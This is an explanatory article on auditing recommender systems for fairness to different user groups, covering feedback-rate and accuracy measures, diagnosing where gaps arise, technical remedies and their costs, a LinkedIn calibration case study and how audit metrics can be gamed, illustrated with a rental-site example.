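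Three of the industry experts looked for the fairest model that kept business results within an agreed limit, rather than setting a minimum standard of fairness. This is almost the reverse of LinkedIn's approach to viewers. Suppose the rental site will accept a fall of at most 0.5% in total saves. If a new model would cut the hide rate for households with children from 1.5% to 1.1% but also cut total saves by 0.8%, the site would reject it. If the site instead had a rule that no group should hide more than 1.2% of its listings, it would have to adopt this model or find another way to meet the limit.

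Academic research may offer these teams few ready-made ways to measure fairness to viewers. While preparing for a separate set of 15 interviews at Spotify, Smith looked for papers introducing new fairness measures for recommenders that a large company could realistically use. Of the 24 papers that qualified, 14 measured fairness only to providers, nine only to the people receiving recommendations, and one to both.

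Smith and colleagues call this "pragmatic fairness", meaning that people settle for an evaluation that is good enough given the time, data and support they have. A feedback-rate audit has some advantages here, because companies already collect the reactions and managers can understand a difference between two percentages. But the experts' experience suggests that a company may choose which groups to compare based on the labels it already has, in which case gender will get much more attention than race or family status.

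### Gaps in stored records

Academics rarely have access to a platform's logs, so they mostly hide part of each person's history in a public dataset and test how well a method predicts it. Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?*, used this approach to test whether recommendations were equally accurate for people of different ages and genders. They found demographic differences in both of the datasets they used, which came from different domains. The differences sometimes followed the size of the groups but not always, so a shortage of data on small groups can't be the whole explanation.

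*Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness* (2021) repeated and extended the analysis. It used the Last.fm 360K dataset, which contains the listening histories of about 360,000 people, and MovieLens 1M, which contains a million film ratings from about 6,000 people. The study measured accuracy by normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a score from 0 to 1 that gives more credit for a correct recommendation near the top of the list. In its simplest form, the calculation is

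- DCG = the sum of 1 ÷ log₂(position + 1) for each hidden favourite that appears in the list
- NDCG = DCG ÷ the highest DCG possible for that person

Suppose a person has two hidden favourites, and the method ranks them first and third. The DCG is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The highest possible DCG, with the favourites ranked first and second, is 1 + 0.63 = 1.63, so the NDCG is 1.5 / 1.63 = 0.92. If the method ranks them fourth and tenth instead, the NDCG is 0.44. The researcher averages these scores within each group, such as women and men, and compares the averages.

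The 2021 study found that recommendations were less accurate for women than for men, and that accuracy fell steadily with users' age. Recommendations were more accurate for people from countries with many users in the data. The differences by age and gender were statistically significant, but the study shows their sizes only in charts. With 360,000 listeners, even a difference too small for anyone to notice can be statistically significant, so the results show the direction of the gaps more clearly than how much they matter.

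How much people had used the service and how popular their choices were both strongly predicted accuracy, and both varied between demographic groups. Women may have used the service less or chosen less popular items, which could explain the gender gap. But adjusting for these differences could hide a real fault, since a woman may have used the service less because it recommended little that she liked.

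Popularity is a particular problem for this kind of test. A method that recommends a well-known song to everybody will often be right, because the song is a favourite of many people, but this does little for someone with unusual tastes. Ekstrand and colleagues describe the interaction between popularity and demographic differences as complex and probably harmful.

The imbalance has continued in newer datasets. Ungruh (2025) reports that women make up about 31% of users in LFM-2b, a large music dataset, and about 28% in MovieLens 1M. Under-18s make up only 8% of users in LFM-2b and 4% in MovieLens 1M, or roughly 240 people in the latter. Methods trained on such data may misrepresent what these groups like.

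The 2025 study of language models by Rampisela and colleagues found very large gaps, but these were between the best-served and worst-served of 29 groups, so they aren't comparable with a difference between women and men.

### Why an accuracy gap is not a feedback gap

A test on stored records scores a recommendation method on how well it finds items that people had already chosen, often after coming across them some other way. A feedback rate depends on how people react to what the platform shows them, so demographic groups can differ on one measure without differing on the other.

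Suppose a method recommends ten films to a woman and ten to a man, and each of them would enjoy six. The man has used the site a lot, and three of his six are among his hidden ratings. The woman has used it less, and only one of her six is among her hidden ratings.

| | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|
| Films recommended | 10 | 10 |
| Films the person would enjoy | 6 | 6 |
| Of those, films in the hidden ratings | 1 | 3 |
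| Measured accuracy | 10% | 30% |
| Positive feedback rate if both like every film they enjoy | 60% | 60% |

The stored records show a gap of 20 percentage points, although the recommendations are equally good. NDCG partly adjusts for the number of hidden favourites, but it can't account for favourites missing from the records.

A test on stored records can also give a high accuracy score when the live negative feedback rate is high. For example, if a music service recommends songs that an older listener has played for decades, the test will count them as successes, but the listener may be bored with them and skip half.

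Stored records have the advantage that they can include items people found through search or friends, which the platform might never have recommended. If women keep finding films they love that the recommender ranks near the bottom, an accuracy test can detect this but a feedback rate can't. An auditor with access to a platform's full records could use both methods.

The public datasets are also old. The users in MovieLens 1M joined the site in 2000, and the academic methods usually tested on it are much simpler than the systems large platforms now use. Even if the 2021 results are correct for those methods, they don't show whether women today get worse recommendations from Instagram or Spotify.

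Results can also differ between kinds of service. Older people got less accurate recommendations in the 2021 study but seemed slightly more satisfied in the Bing audit. Both results can be true because recommending films and answering searches are different tasks. An auditor should therefore not assume that a group that does badly on one service will do badly on another.

### Race and family status

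Most of the published comparisons concern age and gender, because those are the attributes that the datasets and companies have recorded.

| Study | Evidence | Attributes | Result for viewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mehrotra and colleagues | Live searches on Bing | Age, gender | Older people slightly more satisfied, almost no difference by gender |
| Friedberg and colleagues | Live experiments on LinkedIn | Gender | One programme of changes widened the gap in activity between women and men |
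| Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues | A LinkedIn tool that suggests profiles | Gender | No gap reported |
| Osoba and colleagues | Ranking quality on LinkedIn | Race | No statistically significant differences |
| *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness* | Stored records of music and films | Age, gender, country | Lower accuracy for women and older people |
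| Rampisela and colleagues | Stored records of music | Gender, age, continent | Differences of 0.33 and 0.60 between the best-served and worst-served groups |

For race, the main exception is LinkedIn's 2026 test, which used a real product but measured ranking quality instead of users' reactions. There is no well-known example of a platform publishing how often people of different races like, hide or report its recommendations.

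Outside researchers can do little to compare feedback rates by race with the usual datasets. The only personal details in MovieLens 1M are gender, age, occupation and postcode, according to an analysis notebook hosted by Boise State University. Without surnames, researchers can't use the standard American method for estimating race from names and places, and using postcodes alone would mostly compare neighbourhoods.

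Family status is even harder to audit. None of the studies in the table compares parents with people who have no children, and MovieLens has no field for family status. Age is the nearest substitute, but a 35-year-old may have three children or none. A platform that wanted to compare these groups would have to collect the labels itself, and it would have no published gap from a similar service for comparison.

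## What should follow an alert?

An alert does not show why two groups react differently, so investigators should first confirm the data and group labels, reproduce the gap and find where in the system it arises. The platform can then choose a remedy, test it on some of its users and keep measuring the gap after launch. Engineers usually have little time for fairness work, so it makes sense to start with the quickest checks.

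### Confirming the gap

A logging fault is often the quickest explanation to rule out. Suppose an old version of the rental site's app records a hide whenever someone closes a listing, and parents are more likely to have that version. Parents will then seem to dislike their recommendations more than other users do. An engineer can test each version by closing and hiding a known number of listings and comparing those counts with the log. Investigators should also look for out-of-date family-status labels and repeat the comparison among users who reported their own status.

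The investigators try to reproduce the gap by calculating it again for a later period, using the same definitions. If the gap crossed the alert threshold partly by chance, it will usually be smaller the second time. A colleague may also catch a programming error by writing new code from the definitions.

### Finding where the gap arises

A recommender system selects items in several stages, and investigators can count how many suitable items remain after each one. Suppose 300 listings on the rental site meet a typical household's requirements for size, price and area.

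| Suitable listings | With children | Without children |
|---|---|---|
| Available on the site | 300 | 300 |
| Among the 500 candidates retrieved | 6 | 150 |
| Among the 20 shown | 5 | 14 |

The ranking stage kept five of the six suitable candidates for parents, so a better ranking model could add only one more. The main fault is in retrieval, which found only 2% of the suitable listings. If the site had only six suitable homes for parents, changing the software could not increase that number.

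Investigators can also search for the users or items with the largest prediction errors. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues describe how LinkedIn automates this with a decision tree. For each recommendation, the company subtracts the predicted probability from the actual outcome, which is 1 if the desired reaction happened and 0 if it did not. The tree then repeatedly splits the data by whichever characteristic best separates large errors from small ones. LinkedIn limits the tree to three levels, which produces eight groups, few enough for a person to examine. On the rental site, such a tree might show that the model underestimates saves mainly for parents who are new to the site. The investigators should check any such finding on data the tree has not used.

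*Causal Distillation for Alleviating Performance Heterogeneity in Recommender Systems* (2024) attributes uneven accuracy to some users supplying much more data than others and to models amplifying that imbalance during training. In its tests, training one shared model instead of a separate one for each group helped the best-served users more than others. Investigators could therefore test a separate model for the affected group. If predictions for that group improve, the shared model is part of the problem.

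### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Cause | Typical evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Too few suitable items | Few affordable family homes on the site | Recruit more landlords who offer them |
| Too little training data | Predictions improve as the group supplies more data | Collect or reweight data, or explore |
| Missing features | Large errors for homes near schools | Record the distance to schools |
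| Badly chosen objective | Accurate predictions, but poor choices at the top of the list | Change the weights on the predicted reactions |
| Miscalibrated scores | The same score leads to different outcomes in different groups | Calibrate the scores for each group |
| Difficult interface | Some users cannot find the bedroom filter | Redesign the interface |

Several of these remedies need no fairness algorithm. In *Matching Consumer Fairness Objectives & Strategies for RecSys*, Ekstrand and Pera (2022) give the example of a music service that works badly in one region because it has poor information about songs from there. Improving that information would help listeners directly. They also cite a television recommender with an interface suited to children, who could hold up a toy truck to get programmes about trucks.

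Ekstrand and Pera also point out that users rarely compete for good recommendations. Giving one parent a better list of homes usually doesn't make anyone else's list worse. Training a model to minimise the gap can create competition, because the model can narrow the gap by serving the majority worse, but repairing the cause avoids this.

### How the technical remedies work

#### Collecting and reweighting data

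When a model has too little data about a group, the platform can ask members of the group what they want or recruit more of them. It can also give their existing data more weight. A model learns by reducing its total error on past impressions, and engineers can multiply one group's errors by a weight *w*:

- total error = errors for households without children + *w* × errors for households with children

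Households with children account for 40,000 of the rental site's 1,040,000 impressions, or about 4%. Giving each of those impressions a weight of 5 would raise their share of the total weight to 17%. But the site still has only 2,720 favourable reactions from these households, so a large weight also increases the influence of chance patterns on the model. The site could instead discard some of the larger group's data at random until the groups are balanced, but this wastes information.

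#### Fairness terms in training

Engineers can also add a penalty for disparity to the training goal:

- total error = prediction error + *λ* × disparity

The number *λ* sets how much accuracy to give up to reduce the disparity. The disparity could be the difference in prediction error between two groups, but many methods instead try to make recommendations independent of a protected attribute.

In *Post-Training Fairness Control*, Chen, Chen and Zhao (2026) train a recommender against an adversary, a second model that predicts a user's gender from the recommender's stored profile of that user. They alternate between training the adversary to predict gender more accurately and training the recommender to produce profiles that make this harder but still predict what the user will like. Changing the strength of a model's fairness term normally requires retraining, but they train one system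 at several strengths at once, so a platform can switch between them later.

Hiding gender from the recommender is a better remedy for stereotyped recommendations than for a feedback gap. For example, if parents need different homes from other users, removing every sign of parenthood from their profiles could make their recommendations worse.

#### Group-specific calibration

Calibration corrects scores after the model has produced them. Suppose the model predicts a 6% chance that a parent will save each listing in a set, but parents save 9% of them. Group-specific calibration changes the score for parents from 6% to 9% and corrects their other scores in the same way.

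Calibrating predictions for one group, such as parents, will not usually change what they see by itself, because if all their scores rise together, the order of their list stays the same. Calibration can change the order when members of different groups compete in one list, such as candidates in a recruiter's search, or when a ranking combines several predictions. Suppose a rental site ranks homes by the chance of a save minus three times the chance of a hide. Flat A has predicted chances of 10% and 1%, for a score of 7. Flat B has 8% and 0.5%, for a score of 6.5. If parents actually hide both flats twice as often as predicted, the corrected scores are 4 for A and 5 for B, so B moves above A.

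*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method used at Meta that does not require engineers to define the groups. The engineers supply characteristics such as age and country, and a series of decision trees finds combinations for which the predictions are too high or too low. Correcting the predictions for one combination can make those for another less accurate, so the method repeats the search on the corrected predictions until results on separate data stop improving. If the engineers do not supply gender, the method can correct a gender gap only as far as the other characteristics reveal it.

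#### Re-ranking

Re-ranking changes which of the model's suggestions appear, or in what order, without changing the model itself. For example, a program can choose items from each user's original list to maximise the total predicted benefit, subject to a limit on the difference between groups. This is quick to try because it requires no retraining. However, it can't recover a good item, such as a family home, that retrieval missed.

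#### Deliberate exploration

A platform explores when it shows people some items it is unsure about to learn from their reactions. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues propose using a share of sessions, such as 5%, to look for qualified people whom LinkedIn's models overlook. On the rental site, 5% would be one of the 20 listings each household sees.

Some of these experimental recommendations will be bad. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) found that users with short or unstable histories reach their limit for unfamiliar items sooner than other users, a problem that standard fairness measures largely miss. If many parents are new to the rental site, using the same rate of exploration for everyone could annoy the parents it is supposed to help. The site should measure hides of exploratory listings separately.

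### What the remedies cost in accuracy

The evidence is mixed on whether making a recommender fairer makes it less accurate. In *Consumer Fairness in Recommender Systems*, Boratto, Fenu and colleagues (2022) collected 15 published remedies for unfairness to users and could reproduce only eight. They compared these eight on film and music data, with users grouped by gender and age. The remedies did not consistently reduce accuracy, but only a few reduced unfairness substantially. The music results are less certain because that dataset had only 268 users.

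Results for recommenders based on language models also vary. *Towards Fair Large Language Model-based Recommender Systems without Costly Retraining* (2026) reports a remedy for gender bias that improved both fairness and accuracy on film data. But *Reproducing FACTER* (2026) tested another remedy and could not confirm that it makes recommendations depend less on a user's demographic details, one of its main claimed benefits. On film data, measured instability was 0.702 with the remedy and 0.667 without it.

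Other remedies clearly reduce accuracy. In *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Recommender Systems with Explicit Feedback*, Saxena and Jain (2021) adjusted book ratings to correct for readers' bias against women authors. This reduced bias in the recommendations by 25% to 42%, depending on the method and dataset, but increased prediction error by 8% to 18%. The study addressed bias against authors, so it does not show how much closing a gap between readers would increase error.

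Tax and colleagues tested their calibration method on Meta's users, and it performed significantly better than a standard one in 24 of 27 tests. These results show that calibration can improve a live product, but the researchers did not measure feedback gaps between demographic groups.

An average loss in accuracy can also hide which users it affects. Liu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Companion Paper*, compared the most active 5% of users with everyone else, using NDCG, the accuracy score from 0 to 1 described earlier. In one test on film data, their own training method raised the score for less active users from 0.537 to 0.576 but lowered it for the most active from 0.611 to 0.546. In a test on data from the review site Epinions, a re-ranking method lowered the score for both groups, from 0.459 to 0.447 for the most active and from 0.377 to 0.374 for the rest. The gap between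 the groups still narrowed, because the most active users lost more.

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) describes levelling down, a term from philosophy, as making a system worse for a better-served group solely to reduce a disparity, with no direct benefit to the other group. To detect it, the auditor has to publish each group's results before and after a change to the system, as well as the gap between groups.

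### Do the gains last?

A remedy that works in its first month may stop working as the recommender learns from its own recommendations. Many studies cannot show whether this happens. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) reviewed remedies tested with repeated retraining and found that 54% of the studies measured only performance, 17% measured only fairness, and 29% measured both.

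*On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems* (Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach, 2026) simulated about 50 rounds of recommendations. In each round, every user chose and rated one item, and the system retrained. Re-ranking that favoured less popular items worked throughout on a film dataset with many ratings per user, but only at strong settings. On a dataset with fewer ratings for its size, the effect was sometimes small. The simulation concerned fairness to items, so it doesn't show whether a gap between groups of users would stay closed.

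Theoretical results on permanent fixes are also discouraging. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) summarises research in which enforcing fairness at each step failed to produce fairness over the whole period, or even harmed the disadvantaged group. However, in the mathematical model in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026), simple investment policies could remove long-run disparities at low cost. A rough equivalent for the rental site would be to recruit more landlords with family homes instead of adjusting every list. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) concludes that no remedy helps everywhere, because the result depends on how users and creators respond.

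Acting early may also matter. *The Order of Recommendation Matters* (2025) tested a form of exploration designed to help good creators get attention on new platforms. It worked less well on platforms with a history, and in some simulated cases no recommender could undo the advantage of creators who had become popular early.

The rental site can check whether the remedy's effect lasts by leaving a small random sample of each group on the old version for several months. If the hide rate for parents falls equally with both versions, something other than the remedy probably caused the fall. The site should also investigate again when it changes its models, because the cause of the gap may change with them.

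### LinkedIn's "People Also Viewed"

Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues describe one remedy, from diagnosis to live test, for "People Also Viewed", the feature that suggests more profiles to someone who is viewing one. The case began with a 13.3% predictive parity gap for the women whom the feature recommended, rather than a feedback gap between female and male viewers. When a woman and a man had the same score, recommending the woman led to more new connections. The scores for women were therefore too low, and the feature ranked them below men who were less likely to produce a connection.

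The engineers first checked whether the data contained too few women. Among recommended members whose gender was recorded as male or female, 45.3% were women, so a shortage of data was an unlikely cause. An audit found that every feature had a good reason for being in the model. The engineers then ran the decision tree described earlier, and gender was among the characteristics that best separated large errors from small ones. This suggested that the engineers might need to use gender to close the gap.

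LinkedIn's policy was to try other methods first, so its engineers looked for features that could explain the effect of gender. For example, if women's profiles did better only because people were more likely to click on them, adding the probability of a click as a feature would close the gap without using anyone's gender. The engineers tested a large set of general member features and two automated ways of choosing among them. The table includes their main results. The last column gives the chance that the model scores a successful recommendation above an unsuccessful one, where 50% is no better than guessing.

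| Change to the model | Remaining gap | Reduction in points | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | – | 65.1% |
| Add general member features | 13.1% | 0.18 | 66.8% |
| Select features by causal effect | 11.8% | 1.5 | 65.2% |
| Select features by shifts in predictions | 10.7% | 2.6 | 65.5% |
| Add gender as a feature | 2.8% | 10.5 | 65.0% |
| Calibrate scores by gender | 0% | 13.3 | 66.3% |

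Adding general features made the model more accurate but hardly changed the gap. The best method that ignored gender removed only a fifth of the gap. Calibrating by gender closed the gap in tests on stored data and also improved accuracy.

LinkedIn then compared the calibrated model with the old one on live users. The gap shrank, and total profile actions, such as clicking on a recommended profile, rose by 2%. Underrating women had apparently made the product less useful to viewers as well.

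Greater visibility could have brought women more unwanted contact, so LinkedIn also measured how they responded to it.

| Women's reactions | Old model | Calibrated model | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted connection requests | 20.3% | 23.4% | +15.4% |
| Replied to messages | 31.3% | 30.6% | −2.1% |
| Reported unwanted requests | 4.70 per 100,000 | 4.60 per 100,000 | −1.8% |

LinkedIn considered the small fall in replies tolerable and concluded that the change had no harmful side effects. The evidence for that conclusion is limited. The published table has no confidence intervals, and reports are so rare that detecting such a small fall in their rate would normally take more than 700 million observations with each model. The figures are also rates, so if women received 20% more requests, they would file more reports in total even though the rate had fallen.

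The test arms also interfered with each other. LinkedIn assigned viewers to the old or new model, so the same woman could have a corrected score for some viewers and an uncorrected one for others. Her reactions to the resulting requests and messages could reflect both models. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues acknowledge this and call the comparison a reasonable heuristic. They did not publish separate results for female and male viewers, so the case can't show whether calibration would close a viewer feedback gap.

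### Should a remedy use gender or race?

LinkedIn defends calibrating scores by gender against the objection that a fair system should ignore gender. It argues that the original scores already treated women and men unequally, because the same score meant different things for each, and that calibration makes it mean the same for both. The company also argues that a cautious policy must account for the harm of leaving a known bias in place. Where it has to use gender, it prefers to adjust the finished scores, because engineers can see exactly what changed.

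Individuals may still reasonably object to calibrating scores by group, because two people with otherwise identical profiles can receive different scores because one is a woman. Calibration corrects an average, so it will also raise the score of a woman whose chances the model had already estimated correctly. It needs a group label for each person it affects, which makes it hard to apply to race and unsuitable for people who prefer not to disclose their gender. The law may also restrict the use of these labels.

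Another objection is that calibration does too little. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues concede that predictive parity can preserve existing inequality. If a group has rarely used the site, its members may get low scores even when some are highly qualified. The company would address this separately, through exploration and product changes, rather than adjust the calibration to equalize outcomes. This makes responsibilities clearer, but it helps the overlooked members only if someone does the exploration and makes the product changes.

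Some methods use gender only when training a model, not when making recommendations, so fewer systems handle that data. But LinkedIn's survey of methods found that adjusting scores by gender afterwards was by far the most effective way to achieve predictive parity.

Asking viewers what they need is often better than using their demographic group. A rental site can ask how many bedrooms people want and whether they need to live near a school. The answers help parents without assuming that they all want the same thing, and also help a grandparent who looks after children. Using family status directly is harder to justify unless these questions fail to close the gap.

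### Shrinking the gap without improving the service

A team under pressure to reduce a feedback gap can do so without helping anyone. Suppose the rental site moves its hide button into a menu, and both groups use it half as often. The hide rate falls from 1.5% to 0.75% for households with children and from 1.0% to 0.5% for others. The gap halves from 0.5 to 0.25 percentage points, although everyone sees the same listings. The ratio of the two rates is still 1.5, so publishing it alongside the gap would expose the problem.

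If the menu discourages parents more than other users, the ratio will fall too. To check for this, the auditor can repeat the earlier test with flats that are no longer available. If parents used to hide 30% of these and now hide 15%, a drop in their overall hide rate is poor evidence of better recommendations. The site could also show the old button to a random sample of users, or ask users whether their listings were suitable.

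Recommending safer items can have a similar effect. The site could show parents attractive, inexpensive studios that few people hide but that are too small for a family. Checking saves alone might miss this, because people also save homes they only like to look at. Enquiries, viewings, completed rentals and the share of recommended listings with enough bedrooms are better evidence. A team could also lower the impression-weighted hide rate by showing fewer recommendations to people who often hide them. User-weighted rates and the number of people still using the site would help reveal this.

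Meta's housing advertisements show how a formal target can allow such results. A 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice requires the company to bring the race and gender mix of an ad's impressions closer to that of the eligible audience. Its Variance Reduction System does this by adjusting bids in the auctions that decide which ads people see. "Variance" here means roughly the share of impressions that would have to move between groups for the two mixes to match.

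Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, ran 36 pairs of identical ads, with Meta's mitigation system applied to one ad in each pair. In all 18 pairs that tested race, variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. But across all 36 pairs, ads under the system reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12.0% more. When the researchers looked at each group separately for a hair product ad, both groups saw less of the ad under the system in four of six comparisons.

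The settlement's measure has other weaknesses. It counts impressions instead of people, so showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly equal. Meta has to meet the 10% racial target for only 81% of larger ads, and it can choose which ones. Using data on political ads, Imana and colleagues calculated that leaving out the largest 19% could exempt 79% of impressions. They did not show that Meta had used either loophole.

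The researchers also divided an ad's budget equally among Black women, Black men, white women and white men. This generally reached more people in every group than Meta's system did with the same money, so the smaller audience was not necessary for fairness.

A feedback-rate audit needs similar safeguards. The platform should count people as well as impressions, check that no group's service has worsened, and include its largest products. Staff who do not work on the recommender should choose some of the checks and keep details such as which unavailable flats they are using as a test private.
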